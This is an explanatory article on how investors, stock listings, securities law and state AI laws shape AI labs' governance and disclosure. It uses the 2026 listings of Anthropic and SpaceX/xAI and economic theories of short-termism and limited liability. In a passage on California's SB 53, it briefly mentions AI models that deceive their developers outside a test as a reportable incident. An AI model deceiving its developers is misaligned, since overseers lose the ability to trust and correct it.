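# How Outside Investors and Stock Market Listings Change the Governance and Disclosure of AI Companies

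## How AI labs have been owned and funded

AI labs are the organisations that train the most capable artificial intelligence systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are among the best known, and Zhipu and MiniMax are two of their Chinese counterparts. The word "lab" partly dates from when several of them did research and had little or nothing to sell. Training a leading model now costs far more than donors would give, so the labs have turned to outside investors, and in 2026 some sold shares to the public. A company's first sale of shares to the public, together with their admission to a stock exchange, is called a *listing*, or initial public offering (IPO).

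People who follow AI safety disagree about how outside investors and stock market listings affect a lab. Some expect shareholders to press for growth, leading the lab to test less, release models sooner and say less about their dangers. Others point out that securities law requires listed companies to publish their accounts and describe their risks, which private labs could mostly avoid. The effect depends largely on who supplied the money and on what terms, which have differed a lot between labs.

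### Who supplies the money and what they can demand

OpenAI says it was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit. A nonprofit has no owners and relies mainly on donations. Donors can attach conditions to a gift or decline to give again, but they get no claim on profits and no shares to sell. This protects the organisation from people who want a financial return, but it also leaves it with nothing to offer those who would put in billions only if they could make a profit.

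An *investor-backed company* has shares held by venture funds, large technology firms or other outside investors, but they do not trade on an exchange. Investors buy them in negotiated funding rounds, and the price in each round implies a value for the whole company. Because they negotiate, large investors can ask for a board seat, private access to the accounts, or a veto over a sale of the company. Shares are harder to sell, for both investors and employees, because someone has to arrange a buyer. When OpenAI filed for a listing in June 2026, it also planned a sale in which staff could cash in shares. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, noted that this sale would ease some of the near-term pressure on the company to give staff a way to sell.

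In 2019 OpenAI adopted a hybrid structure, setting up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capping what investors could earn from it. Microsoft became the main backer. According to The Decoder, it had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and reportedly had a claim on roughly 49% of the profits. OpenAI replaced this structure in October 2025. Microsoft received a 27% stake worth around $135 billion, as Fortune (2025) reported, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control. The new structure has no caps, and all shareholders hold ordinary equity that grows in proportion with the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Investors therefore keep gaining as the company grows, even past the point where a cap would have stopped their returns. The nonprofit gave up its claim on profits above the caps. The writer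 Zvi Mowshowitz argued, in a post that Transformer cited, that a fair price for that claim would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares.

Microsoft is also a *strategic investor*, meaning that it supplies, buys from or competes with the company it invests in. Such investors often want things that a pension fund would have no use for. Under the 2025 deal, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models that an independent panel verifies as artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of work). It gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI gained more freedom to raise money elsewhere.

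The October 2025 deal also turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic has the same legal form, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states its purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A public benefit corporation can be private, like OpenAI, or listed, like Anthropic, and adopting the form does not itself raise money. Investors in either company are entitled to a share of any profit the directors pay out, as in any other company, but they cannot insist that profit is the directors' only duty.

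Other labs are part of a larger company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Meta built its AI group in-house. The parent funds the lab from its other businesses and can demand more or less anything, from a change of leadership to a product deadline. The public can buy shares only in the parent. The same now holds for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which merged with his rocket company SpaceX shortly before SpaceX listed, according to *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (Ruwitch, 2026). Most of SpaceX's revenue comes from its Starlink satellite internet service, while xAI accounts for the largest part of the market that SpaceX hopes to reach, according to *Musk's SpaceX prices record $75 billion IPO at $135 a share* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report. Shareholders who dislike how xAI handles safety can sell their SpaceX shares, but doing so also gives up their stake in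 the rocket and satellite businesses.

Anyone with a brokerage account can invest in a listed company. Before a US listing, the company files a registration document, *Form S-1*, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The part given to investors is called the *prospectus*. Small shareholders don't negotiate terms with the company, but they get the information the law requires, whatever votes the company's charter attaches to their shares, and the ability to sell within seconds. If enough of them sell, the share price falls. The company then has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money, and the shares it pays its staff with are worth less.

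### The record so far

Most of the moves came within about a year, as the table shows. Two labs are exceptions, because their parent companies went public before they had an AI lab.

| Date | Company | Event | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Meta (then Facebook) | Sets up an AI research group, a year after its own listing | Part of a listed company |
| 2014 | DeepMind | Google, listed since 2004, buys it | Subsidiary of a listed company |
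| 2015 | OpenAI | Founders set it up | Nonprofit |
| 2019 | OpenAI | Creates a capped-profit arm; Microsoft starts to invest | Investor-backed, under a nonprofit |
| 2021 | Anthropic | Former OpenAI staff found it | Investor-backed |
| October 28, 2025 | OpenAI | Completes its restructuring and ends the profit caps | Investor-backed public benefit corporation |
| January 8, 2026 | Zhipu | Lists in Hong Kong | Listed |
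| January 9, 2026 | MiniMax | Lists in Hong Kong | Listed |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Raises $122 billion at a value of $852 billion | Investor-backed |
| May 20, 2026 | SpaceX, owner of xAI | Files its S-1 | Investor-backed |
| May 28, 2026 | Anthropic | Announces a $65 billion round at a value of $965 billion | Investor-backed public benefit corporation |
| June 1, 2026 | Anthropic | Submits a draft S-1 confidentially | Unchanged |
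| June 8, 2026 | OpenAI | Announces its own confidential S-1 | Unchanged |
| June 12, 2026 | SpaceX, owner of xAI | Shares begin trading on Nasdaq | Listed |
| October 26, 2026 | Anthropic | Files its S-1 publicly | Unchanged |
| November 19, 2026 | Anthropic | Shares begin trading on Nasdaq | Listed public benefit corporation |

The SEC reviews a confidential draft before the public can read it. When Anthropic (2026) announced its draft, it gave no price or number of shares, and said only that it now had the option to go public. Outsiders could not read the S-1 until almost five months later.

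OpenAI's filing is still confidential. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the listing would slip to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By December 1 the company was expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was seeking more private money in the meantime. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) put the fundraising target at no more than $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September OpenAI had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it lowered both figures after investors showed less interest than it had expected.

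### How large the two American listings were

SpaceX raised $75 billion in its IPO, which Geo News described as a record for any IPO. It sold about 555.6 million shares at $135 each, a price that valued the company at $1.77 trillion. Buyers in the offering got a little over 4% of the 13.08 billion shares outstanding, and Musk kept 82% of the votes.

Anthropic broke the record five months later. News reports give different figures for the size of its offering, mainly because they include different things. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a base offering of about $81 billion, the figure in most headlines. The underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, also used their full option to buy another 147 million shares. This brought the total to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion, according to the closing notice from Anthropic (2026). Existing shareholders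 sold about 2% of those shares, so $91.6 billion before fees went to the company.

Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price, bringing the total to $119.5 billion. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Nearly all design or make chips, and two run large cloud businesses. Google's own lab competes with Anthropic, and Microsoft holds more than a quarter of OpenAI. The privately sold shares carry no votes except where the law requires them, so any influence the seven buyers have over Anthropic probably comes through supply contracts and personal contact.

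The valuations vary for a similar reason. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, and about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive later. Both numbers come from a Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. The public bought roughly 6% of the company on the fully diluted count. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed at $97.17, for a market value of about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report. Anthropic still received $83 a share, because a company gets money when it issues shares. After that, the share price affects the company mostly through staff pay and the terms on which it can raise more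 money.

### Why the labs need so much

Most of the money goes on computing. A lab needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and the buildings and electricity to run them, to train models and answer customers' requests. AsiaOne reported that Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, and took on another $5 billion in computing costs in the third quarter. SpaceX also named AI computing among the uses for the money it raised, alongside rockets and satellites, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026).

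Anthropic was raising money to expand, not to cover heavy losses in its day-to-day business. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, and its operating loss was $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but that includes non-operating items on bonds that convert into shares. Anthropic has committed to nearly $900 billion of computing spending with partners that include Amazon and Google. That is about seven and a half times everything it raised in November, and about eleven years of revenue at the October rate of $81 billion a year. The listing covers only a fraction of this commitment. The rest has to come from customers, lenders and further share sales, so Anthropic will have reason to care what investors think for a long time.

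Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some of its computing providers also rely on outside financing to buy chips and build capacity, and that if they cannot get it, the capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive.

AI labs need such large sums only to stay at the frontier, and a lab content to remain a year or two behind the leaders could spend much less. Investors are paying for labs to compete there. One of them, Peter Singlehurst, told Reuters that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier". The strategy justifies the sums if he is right, but otherwise the labs have made themselves dependent on investors for less than they hoped to gain.

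### Separating ownership from everything else

A simple comparison of Anthropic before and after November 19 cannot show whether the listing caused a change in disclosure. Suppose that in early 2027 the company publishes a less detailed system card, the report that a developer releases with a new model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Shareholders might be the reason, as a critic of the listing would say. It is also possible that a rival released a strong model the week before, that lawyers objected to a paragraph, or that the tests were no longer informative because the model passed all of them.

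The effect of ownership is especially hard to isolate in this industry because so much else changed in the same months. The number of Anthropic customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 by the end of September 2026. In September, according to AsiaOne, OpenAI's newest model took about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the expense platform Ramp, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, was looking to use Anthropic's models less as it built more of its own. Governments were writing new rules for AI. Any of these changes could affect what a lab charges, when it releases a model or how much it publishes, whoever its shareholders are.

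Some factors that affect how a lab behaves also lead it to list on the stock market. More capable models require different tests and release decisions, and they also cost more to train, which leads labs to raise money by listing. A study could therefore find that listed labs behave differently even if listing had no effect.

Any effect of a listing may begin before the listing date, since a company that plans to sell shares in November has reason to look attractive to investors in June. Securities law also limits what a company may say outside its filings around the time of an offering, known as the quiet period, so an executive who suddenly stops talking about risk may simply be following a lawyer's instructions.

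Comparing AI labs with one another is of limited help. OpenAI, the most obvious unlisted counterpart to Anthropic, submitted its own draft S-1 within about a week of Anthropic's and has been preparing for the same investors. SpaceX is mostly a rocket and satellite business controlled by one man. Google and Meta listed before they had AI labs, so their labs can't be compared before and after listing. There has also been little time to observe changes at Anthropic, whose shares had traded for only sixteen days by December 5, 2026.

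Economists who study listings in other industries avoid some of this problem with a *natural experiment*, which compares similar firms that were affected differently by an event outside their control. For instance, a sudden market slump may stop one company's listing just after a similar company has listed. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would not be a natural experiment, because OpenAI chose to postpone its listing and Anthropic chose to go ahead. Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and according to Garfinkle's headline, the markets were not to blame. Whatever led the two companies to choose differently could also explain later differences in how they behave.

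## What securities and AI laws make a company disclose

Anthropic published far more about its finances in October 2026 than it ever had before. This is weak evidence that investors made it more open, because US law requires any company to publish its accounts before it sells shares to the public. Quiet-period rules, which restrict what a company can say around an offering, also explain some silences. Readers need to know what the law required or restricted before they can judge what a lab chose to disclose.

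### From the first draft to the first trade

A US listing usually begins with a confidential draft of the Form S-1. SEC staff will review it privately if the company promises to publish the filing and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before its *road show*, the meetings where it pitches the shares to investors. This condition appears in the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, and the SEC kept it for IPOs when it widened confidential review in March 2025, according to the law firm Fried Frank (2025). Outsiders had 23 days to read Anthropic's public filing before the company priced its shares.

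A company may announce at this stage that it plans to list, but Rule 135 limits what the announcement can include. The permitted facts, listed in eCFR's *Notice of proposed registered offerings*, are the company's name, the amount and basic terms of the securities, how much existing holders will sell, the expected timing, and a brief statement of the offering's manner and purpose. The company can't name its banks and has to state that the notice is not an offer. Anthropic cited this rule in its June announcement, so the fact that it ran to only a few sentences is not a sign of secrecy.

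SEC staff then send written comments asking the company to correct, explain or add to the draft. The company has to resolve all of them before it can sell shares, according to the SEC's *Filing Review Process*. The SEC publishes the comments and the company's replies no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, according to Romanek's *Corp Fin Issues New Guidance Further Accommodating Nonpublic Draft Registration Statements*. For Anthropic, this means outsiders can't check whether the staff asked about safety until mid-December at the earliest.

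The public S-1 contains up to three years of audited accounts, the main risks, the planned use of the money, executives' pay, major contracts and lawsuits, and the names of anyone who owns more than 5% of the shares. Management must also describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on results. The SEC does not specifically require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities or safety tests. A lab has to discuss them only if they are material and bear on a required topic, or if leaving them out would make something else in the document misleading.

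During the road show, the company may make oral offers and certain written ones, but it can't yet sign binding agreements to sell (Free Writings, *What's the Deal?*, 2022). Sales start once the registration becomes effective. By statute this happens 20 days after filing, but a company can postpone the date and later ask the SEC to set one (SEC, *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers with Certain Mandatory Arbitration*, 2025). The SEC mainly checks whether the disclosure is complete and does not judge whether the price is fair or the company's models are safe.

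### What a company may say in the quiet period

The SEC uses the term "quiet period", which the statutes do not define, for a period lasting at least from when a company files its registration statement until the statement takes effect. An improper offer of shares during this period counts as "gun-jumping", and the SEC and the courts read "offer" broadly enough to include publicity that might stir interest in the company. Law firms tell their clients to be careful much earlier. Ropes & Gray's *Communications During an IPO* dates the start of the period from the decision to list, and advises executives not to give figures for the size of their market or for future prospects.

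Under Rule 169, reproduced in eCFR's *Exemption from sections 2(a)(10) and 5(c)*, a company may keep releasing factual business information and advertising if it has released the same type before, in a similar way and at similar times, and if it addresses customers or suppliers rather than investors. A system card for a new model probably qualifies if the lab has published one with every earlier model. A new kind of safety report is harder to fit under the exemption. So is a forecast of AI capabilities in five years, because the rule covers only facts. A lab that wants to start publishing more about risk therefore has a legal reason to start well before listing or wait until afterwards.

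Another exemption, Rule 163A, protects statements made more than 30 days before the first public filing, as long as they do not mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them circulating later. A confidential draft does not count as a public filing. For Anthropic, the cutoff fell on September 26. According to Ropes & Gray, the restricted period for shares on a major exchange ends 25 days after the registration statement takes effect, or around December 13 in Anthropic's case. These restrictions may explain why Anthropic's executives left some things unsaid this autumn.

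Companies are cautious because breaking the gun-jumping rules lets some or all of the buyers in the IPO demand their money back, even if the offending statement was true and they never relied on it. More often, the SEC just delays the offering until the publicity fades, which can also be expensive. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in May 2026 that he would welcome reform of the rules, which are more than 20 years old, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026).

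Large institutions can hear more from a company than the public does. Rule 163B lets a company privately gauge their interest before or after it files a registration statement, and it does not have to file what it told them, according to FindLaw's text of *Exemption from section 5(b)(1) and section 5(c) of the Act*. A big fund could question a lab about its safety tests months before the S-1 became public, and the lab's answers would not be on the public record.

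### Who is liable for a false statement

Liability is strictest for the registration document. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the document, when it took effect, contained a false statement of material fact or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defence. The executives who signed, the directors and the underwriters are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care, and auditors are liable for the accounts they certified. Damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offering price, so buyers cannot collect Section 11 damages from Anthropic while its shares trade above $83.

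After a company lists, its shareholders mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, which requires proof of intent or recklessness. The rule also covers private share sales, so investor-backed labs could not legally lie to their investors even before listing, though they could say nothing to everyone else. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone does not violate Rule 10b-5, but a statement that misleads by leaving out facts can. A company therefore risks liability if it describes a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened. The SEC brought such a case against Facebook in 2019.

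The value of these rights depends on whether shareholders can sue together. A person who lost $2,000 will not hire a securities lawyer alone, but a class action can combine thousands of such losses. For decades companies assumed that the SEC would block a listing if the company's charter forced shareholders into private arbitration. In September 2025 the SEC announced that such a clause would no longer affect its decision on a listing. Covington's *The SEC's Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* (2025) called this "a dramatic change".

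The SEC based its new position on Supreme Court rulings. In 1953 the Court held that investors could not sign away their right to sue in court, but abandoned that view in the late 1980s. In a 2013 antitrust case, the Court enforced an arbitration clause even though arbitrating one claim would have cost more than the claimant could win. The SEC reasoned that securities law gives no stronger right to a class action than antitrust law does. It accepted that arbitration clauses might remove some investors' financial reason to sue, and took no view on whether companies should adopt them.

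SpaceX was the first major company to use the policy. Its charter combines arbitration with waivers of class actions and jury trials, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026), and its prospectus warned that these terms may discourage litigation. If more than three similar claims are filed within three years, the others must wait until the first is decided. That result serves as a benchmark but doesn't bind the other claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the listing until SpaceX dropped compulsory arbitration, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026), but trading began two days later.

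SpaceX could do this because it had moved its legal home to Texas. Delaware law effectively rules out mandatory arbitration clauses, according to Mondaq's *SEC Issues Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions*, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, has the same disclosure duties as Anthropic, but its small shareholders have a much weaker way to enforce them.

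### Reports after the listing

A listed company files an annual report on Form 10-K, with audited accounts and an updated description of its risks, and a shorter report on Form 10-Q after each of the other three quarters. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each report, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. Between these reports, the company must report a fixed list of events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. The list includes the departure of a director, the signing or loss of a major contract, and a cyberattack that the company judges to be material, but not a model's failure in a safety test. Nasdaq's rules call for companies to release material news promptly, but shareholders generally can't sue to enforce those rules.

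Regulation FD also prohibits a listed company from giving material information to selected investors unless they agree to keep it confidential or the company makes it public. The rule does not apply to private labs.

These reports may become less frequent. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file twice a year instead of quarterly (*Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). The new Form 10-S would contain the same types of information as the 10-Q but cover six months (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). Debevoise's *Breaking the Quarterly Cycle* (2026) calculated that companies whose financial year ends in December could switch in early 2027 if the SEC adopts the rule in 2026. It was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026)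 argued that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. Groups representing financial advisers and analysts also object that the change would widen information gaps (Almazora, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, 2026).

The difference would be large for a company growing as fast as an AI lab. Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter after a profitable second quarter. If it had already been listed and reporting twice a year, it could have left that loss out of its filings until the annual report.

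The proposal is part of a wider effort to make listing more attractive, which WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates Capital Markets Edition* (2026) links to Atkins's slogan "Make IPOs Great Again". Other proposals would give newly listed companies more time before the fullest disclosure duties apply, according to Husch Blackwell's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Public Company Securities Offerings and Reporting Requirements*. The SEC has also proposed formally repealing its 2024 climate disclosure rules, so it seems unlikely to write new rules about the dangers of AI. Listed companies may soon have to disclose less than they do now, which could reduce the scrutiny that a listing brings.

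Hong Kong, where Zhipu and MiniMax listed, imposes a broader duty. Listed companies must publish price-sensitive inside information as soon as reasonably practicable, with exceptions for matters such as trade secrets. Chapter 18C of the listing rules also admits "specialist technology" companies that are too small or unprofitable for the ordinary tests, if they disclose more about their research spending and path to commercial sales. Zhipu used this route, and its draft prospectus, on the exchange's site HKEXnews, opens with a warning that the company could not meet the ordinary tests of profit, revenue and cash flow. It also reports that annual revenue rose from 57.4 million yuan in 2022 to 312.4 million in 2024. Chapter 18C accepts AI as a qualifying sector but sets no safety standard for models.

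### How to decide whether a fact is material

Most of these duties depend on whether a fact is material. Under the Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For uncertain events, the court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on weighing the event's probability and its magnitude together. The company in that case had denied holding merger talks that were under way.

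A hypothetical AI company has quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion. Its next model, whose launch is worth $4 billion, fails a safety test, and staff put the chance of a delay at 30%.

Expected loss = 0.30 × $4 billion = $1.2 billion

Share of quarterly revenue = $1.2 billion ÷ $16.8 billion ≈ 7%

Accountants often start from a threshold of 5% when assessing errors in accounts, although SEC staff have warned since 1999 that no percentage alone determines whether an error is material. By that rough standard, the failed test looks material, but each input can be disputed. If three-quarters of the sales would still arrive after a delay, the loss is $1 billion rather than $4 billion, and the expected loss falls to $300 million, or less than 2% of the quarter's revenue. The original $1.2 billion is also less than 2% if lawyers compare it with a full year's revenue. The 30% probability is a guess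 too, and a manager who wants to launch may honestly guess 10%.

The arithmetic can also leave out things investors care about. A failed test might matter more to a company that markets itself as safe, because customers could start to doubt its other models. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court held that reports of people losing their sense of smell after using a cold remedy could be material even though they were too few to be statistically significant. An AI company would therefore struggle to argue that a single alarming result can never be material.

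A company does not always have to disclose a material fact immediately. If our invented company is about to list, it should disclose the failed test in its S-1. If it is already listed in the US, it can often wait for the next quarterly report, as long as it has not told investors the launch is on schedule and does not sell shares in the meantime.

The larger limitation is that materiality measures importance to investors. Suppose another test indicates a 1% chance that the model will cause $100 billion of damage to strangers, and the company would have to pay only $2 billion of that. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected payment is $20 million, about 0.1% of quarterly revenue. Nearly all the harm is an *external cost*, meaning it falls on people other than the company, its customers and its shareholders, so securities law might never require the company to disclose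 the risk.

### Laws that apply whether or not a lab is listed

State AI laws cover some of this gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that sets out which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines this risk by harm to the public, regardless of the effect on the share price, and sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

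Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These reports are exempt from public records requests. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter, and only the state attorney general can seek them.

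New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and follows a similar model. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028. No other state had required such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Securities law has required outside auditors for company accounts since the 1930s, but AI labs could assess their own safety work until Illinois acted.

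Delaware also requires public benefit corporations to send shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how they have promoted their public purpose and the interests of the people they affect. The board itself sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress, and assesses the company's success in meeting them. The law does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, although the company's charter can. A stock market listing widens access somewhat, because anyone who buys a share becomes entitled to the statement.

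The table compares what each regime brings out and who receives it.

| Regime | Finances | Ownership | Incidents | Safety policies | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US listing | Public | Public, for holders above 5% | Public for material cyberattacks; otherwise depends on the next report and earlier statements | Public where material to required topics | Public where material to required topics |
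| Hong Kong listing | Public | Public, for large holders | Public if price-sensitive | Public if price-sensitive | Public if price-sensitive |
| California SB 53 | No | No | State, within 15 days | Public | Public summary at release; state for internal use |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Registration with the state | State, within 72 hours | Public | Much as in California |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | No | No | State | Public | Independent audits from 2028 |
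| Delaware benefit statement | No | No | Board's choice, to shareholders | Board's choice, to shareholders | Board's choice, to shareholders |

A failed test can still go undisclosed under all of these requirements. Suppose the invented company decides its model is too dangerous and never releases it. A bad test result is not normally a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, a category that mostly covers actual harm and models that deceive their developers outside a test. Without a release, the company does not have to publish a summary. The state might learn of the danger if staff use the model internally, but the public would not. Shareholders would hear about it only if the cancelled launch was large enough to be material, and even then the company could report the lost revenue with very little detail about what the model had done.

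## Theories of how investors affect a lab's conduct

Where the law lets a lab choose what to test, publish or release, the choice depends on what its managers and owners stand to gain. Economists and lawyers have several theories of how investors change those incentives, and they disagree even about whether investors make a company more or less careful. Most of the theories are older than the AI labs, so their assumptions may not hold for these companies.

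### Pressure to raise current profit

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers may damage their company to improve this year's profit even when investors understand exactly what the managers are doing. Many economists had dismissed the complaint that stock markets make managers short-sighted, because they thought investors were not easily fooled and such behavior would only lower the share price.

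In Stein's model, a manager can raise this year's profit by skipping spending that would have paid off later. Investors see the profit but not the skipped spending, and they use it to predict future profits. The manager expects to sell some shares soon, so he cares about today's share price.

Suppose a lab spends $100 million a year on safety tests, which its accounts combine with other operating costs. Skipping the tests adds $100 million to this year's profit but costs $130 million next year in repairs and lost customers. At a discount rate of 10%, next year's loss is worth about $118 million today, so skipping them makes the company about $18 million poorer. A manager who planned to keep all her shares would run the tests.

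Now suppose she will sell 10% of her shares this year, and investors treat 20% of any rise in profit as permanent. They take the extra $100 million as a sign of $20 million more every year, which adds $200 million to the company's value. Scaled up as if she owned the whole company, her calculation is:

Gain this year = $100 million + 10% × $200 million = $120 million

Loss next year = 90% × $130 million ÷ 1.10 ≈ $106 million

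She skips the tests. In Stein's general formula, the manager skips any unseen spending that returns less than this:

Required return = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − π) × (1 + πα ÷ r) − 1

Here r is the discount rate, π is the fraction of her shares she will sell, and α is the fraction of a rise in profit that investors treat as permanent. With the invented lab's figures, the required return is 47%, but it would be 10% if she sold no shares.

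Investors in the model know that managers do this, so they mark down reported profits to allow for it. The manager still can't stop, because restoring the tests would lower profit by $100 million, and investors would mistake the drop for weaker business. Each year the lab saves $100 million but pays $130 million for the previous year's cut, which leaves it $30 million worse off than if the cuts had never begun.

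The argument applies only to spending that outsiders can't see. Stein thought managers were least likely to cut spending on factories and equipment, which shows up clearly in the accounts. At an AI lab, managers would then be less likely to cut spending on chips and data centres than the hours staff spend looking for faults in a model. Reporting safety spending separately might help, but Stein's example suggests it may not be enough. Analog Devices, a chip maker, invested in small technology firms whose losses stayed out of its profit figures until an accounting change in 1985. Analog then reported these costs on a separate line, yet its new investments in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research spending kept growing. This is only one company, and other changes may have contributed to the fall.

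The pressure also depends on how much investors can infer about the future from current profit. They can infer little if the company is a start-up whose main product doesn't exist yet. If investors treated only 2% of a rise in profit as permanent, the required return in the example would fall from 47% to 25%. Stein repeated a joke about technology analysts: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, so it may be close to the point where investors start to worry about its current earnings.

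A listing makes shares easier to sell and provides a new public price each day, and both could make managers care more about the current price. But in Stein's model, needing to issue new shares creates the same kind of pressure, and private labs have constantly needed to issue them. The pressure may therefore change fairly little on the day of listing.

By contrast, the economist Michael Jensen, whose view Stein discussed at length, saw pressure from shareholders as a useful check on managers who waste money. On this view, managers complain about the pressure because they want to be left alone. Some of a lab's safety budget could also be wasteful, so a cut after a listing would not prove that Stein was right. Stein's theory is also hard to test, as he acknowledged, because it predicts cuts in the spending that accounts don't show.

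### Harm that shareholders do not pay for

In Stein's model, managers cut spending that shareholders would have wanted to keep. But shareholders may not want to pay for safeguards that mainly protect other people, because they have *limited liability*, which means they can lose the value of their shares but nobody can make them pay the company's remaining debts. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause.

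Suppose a company worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The 1% and $10 trillion figures are hypothetical.

Expected harm to society = 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion

Shareholders' largest expected loss = 1% × $1.75 trillion = $17.5 billion

Spending $30 billion on a safeguard that removed this risk would be well worth it for society, but shareholders would lose money on it. The $17.5 billion figure is an upper limit, because shareholders lose everything only if courts hold the company responsible or the disaster destroys its business. They would lose less if the government rescued the company, and Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that governments can't credibly promise to let a critical industry fail.

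This arithmetic is the same whether or not a company is listed. Private companies also have limited liability, and even a nonprofit can't pay out more than it has. A rising valuation gives shareholders more to lose. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, shareholders' largest expected loss from the same risk would have been $9.65 billion. Growth could therefore make owners more careful, unless the company's models become dangerous faster than its shares gain value.

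Limited liability also matters much less for smaller accidents. A company worth $1.75 trillion could probably pay for $50 billion of damage, and its shareholders would bear the cost if courts made it pay. Trout reports strong evidence from environmental accidents that companies take less care when the harm exceeds what they can pay.

Owners' desire for the company to survive may change how much care it takes. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners also lose their future profits if the company fails. The company may take more care than is efficient if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival, but it takes even less care than limited liability alone would explain if the main threat is poor profits. The second case applies to any lab that expects to fail if it falls behind its rivals, whoever owns it.

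### How a social mission can wear away

Some shareholders would give up profit to avoid harming strangers. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, explained how a company could abandon its social aims even if most of its owners felt this way. They called this "amoral drift".

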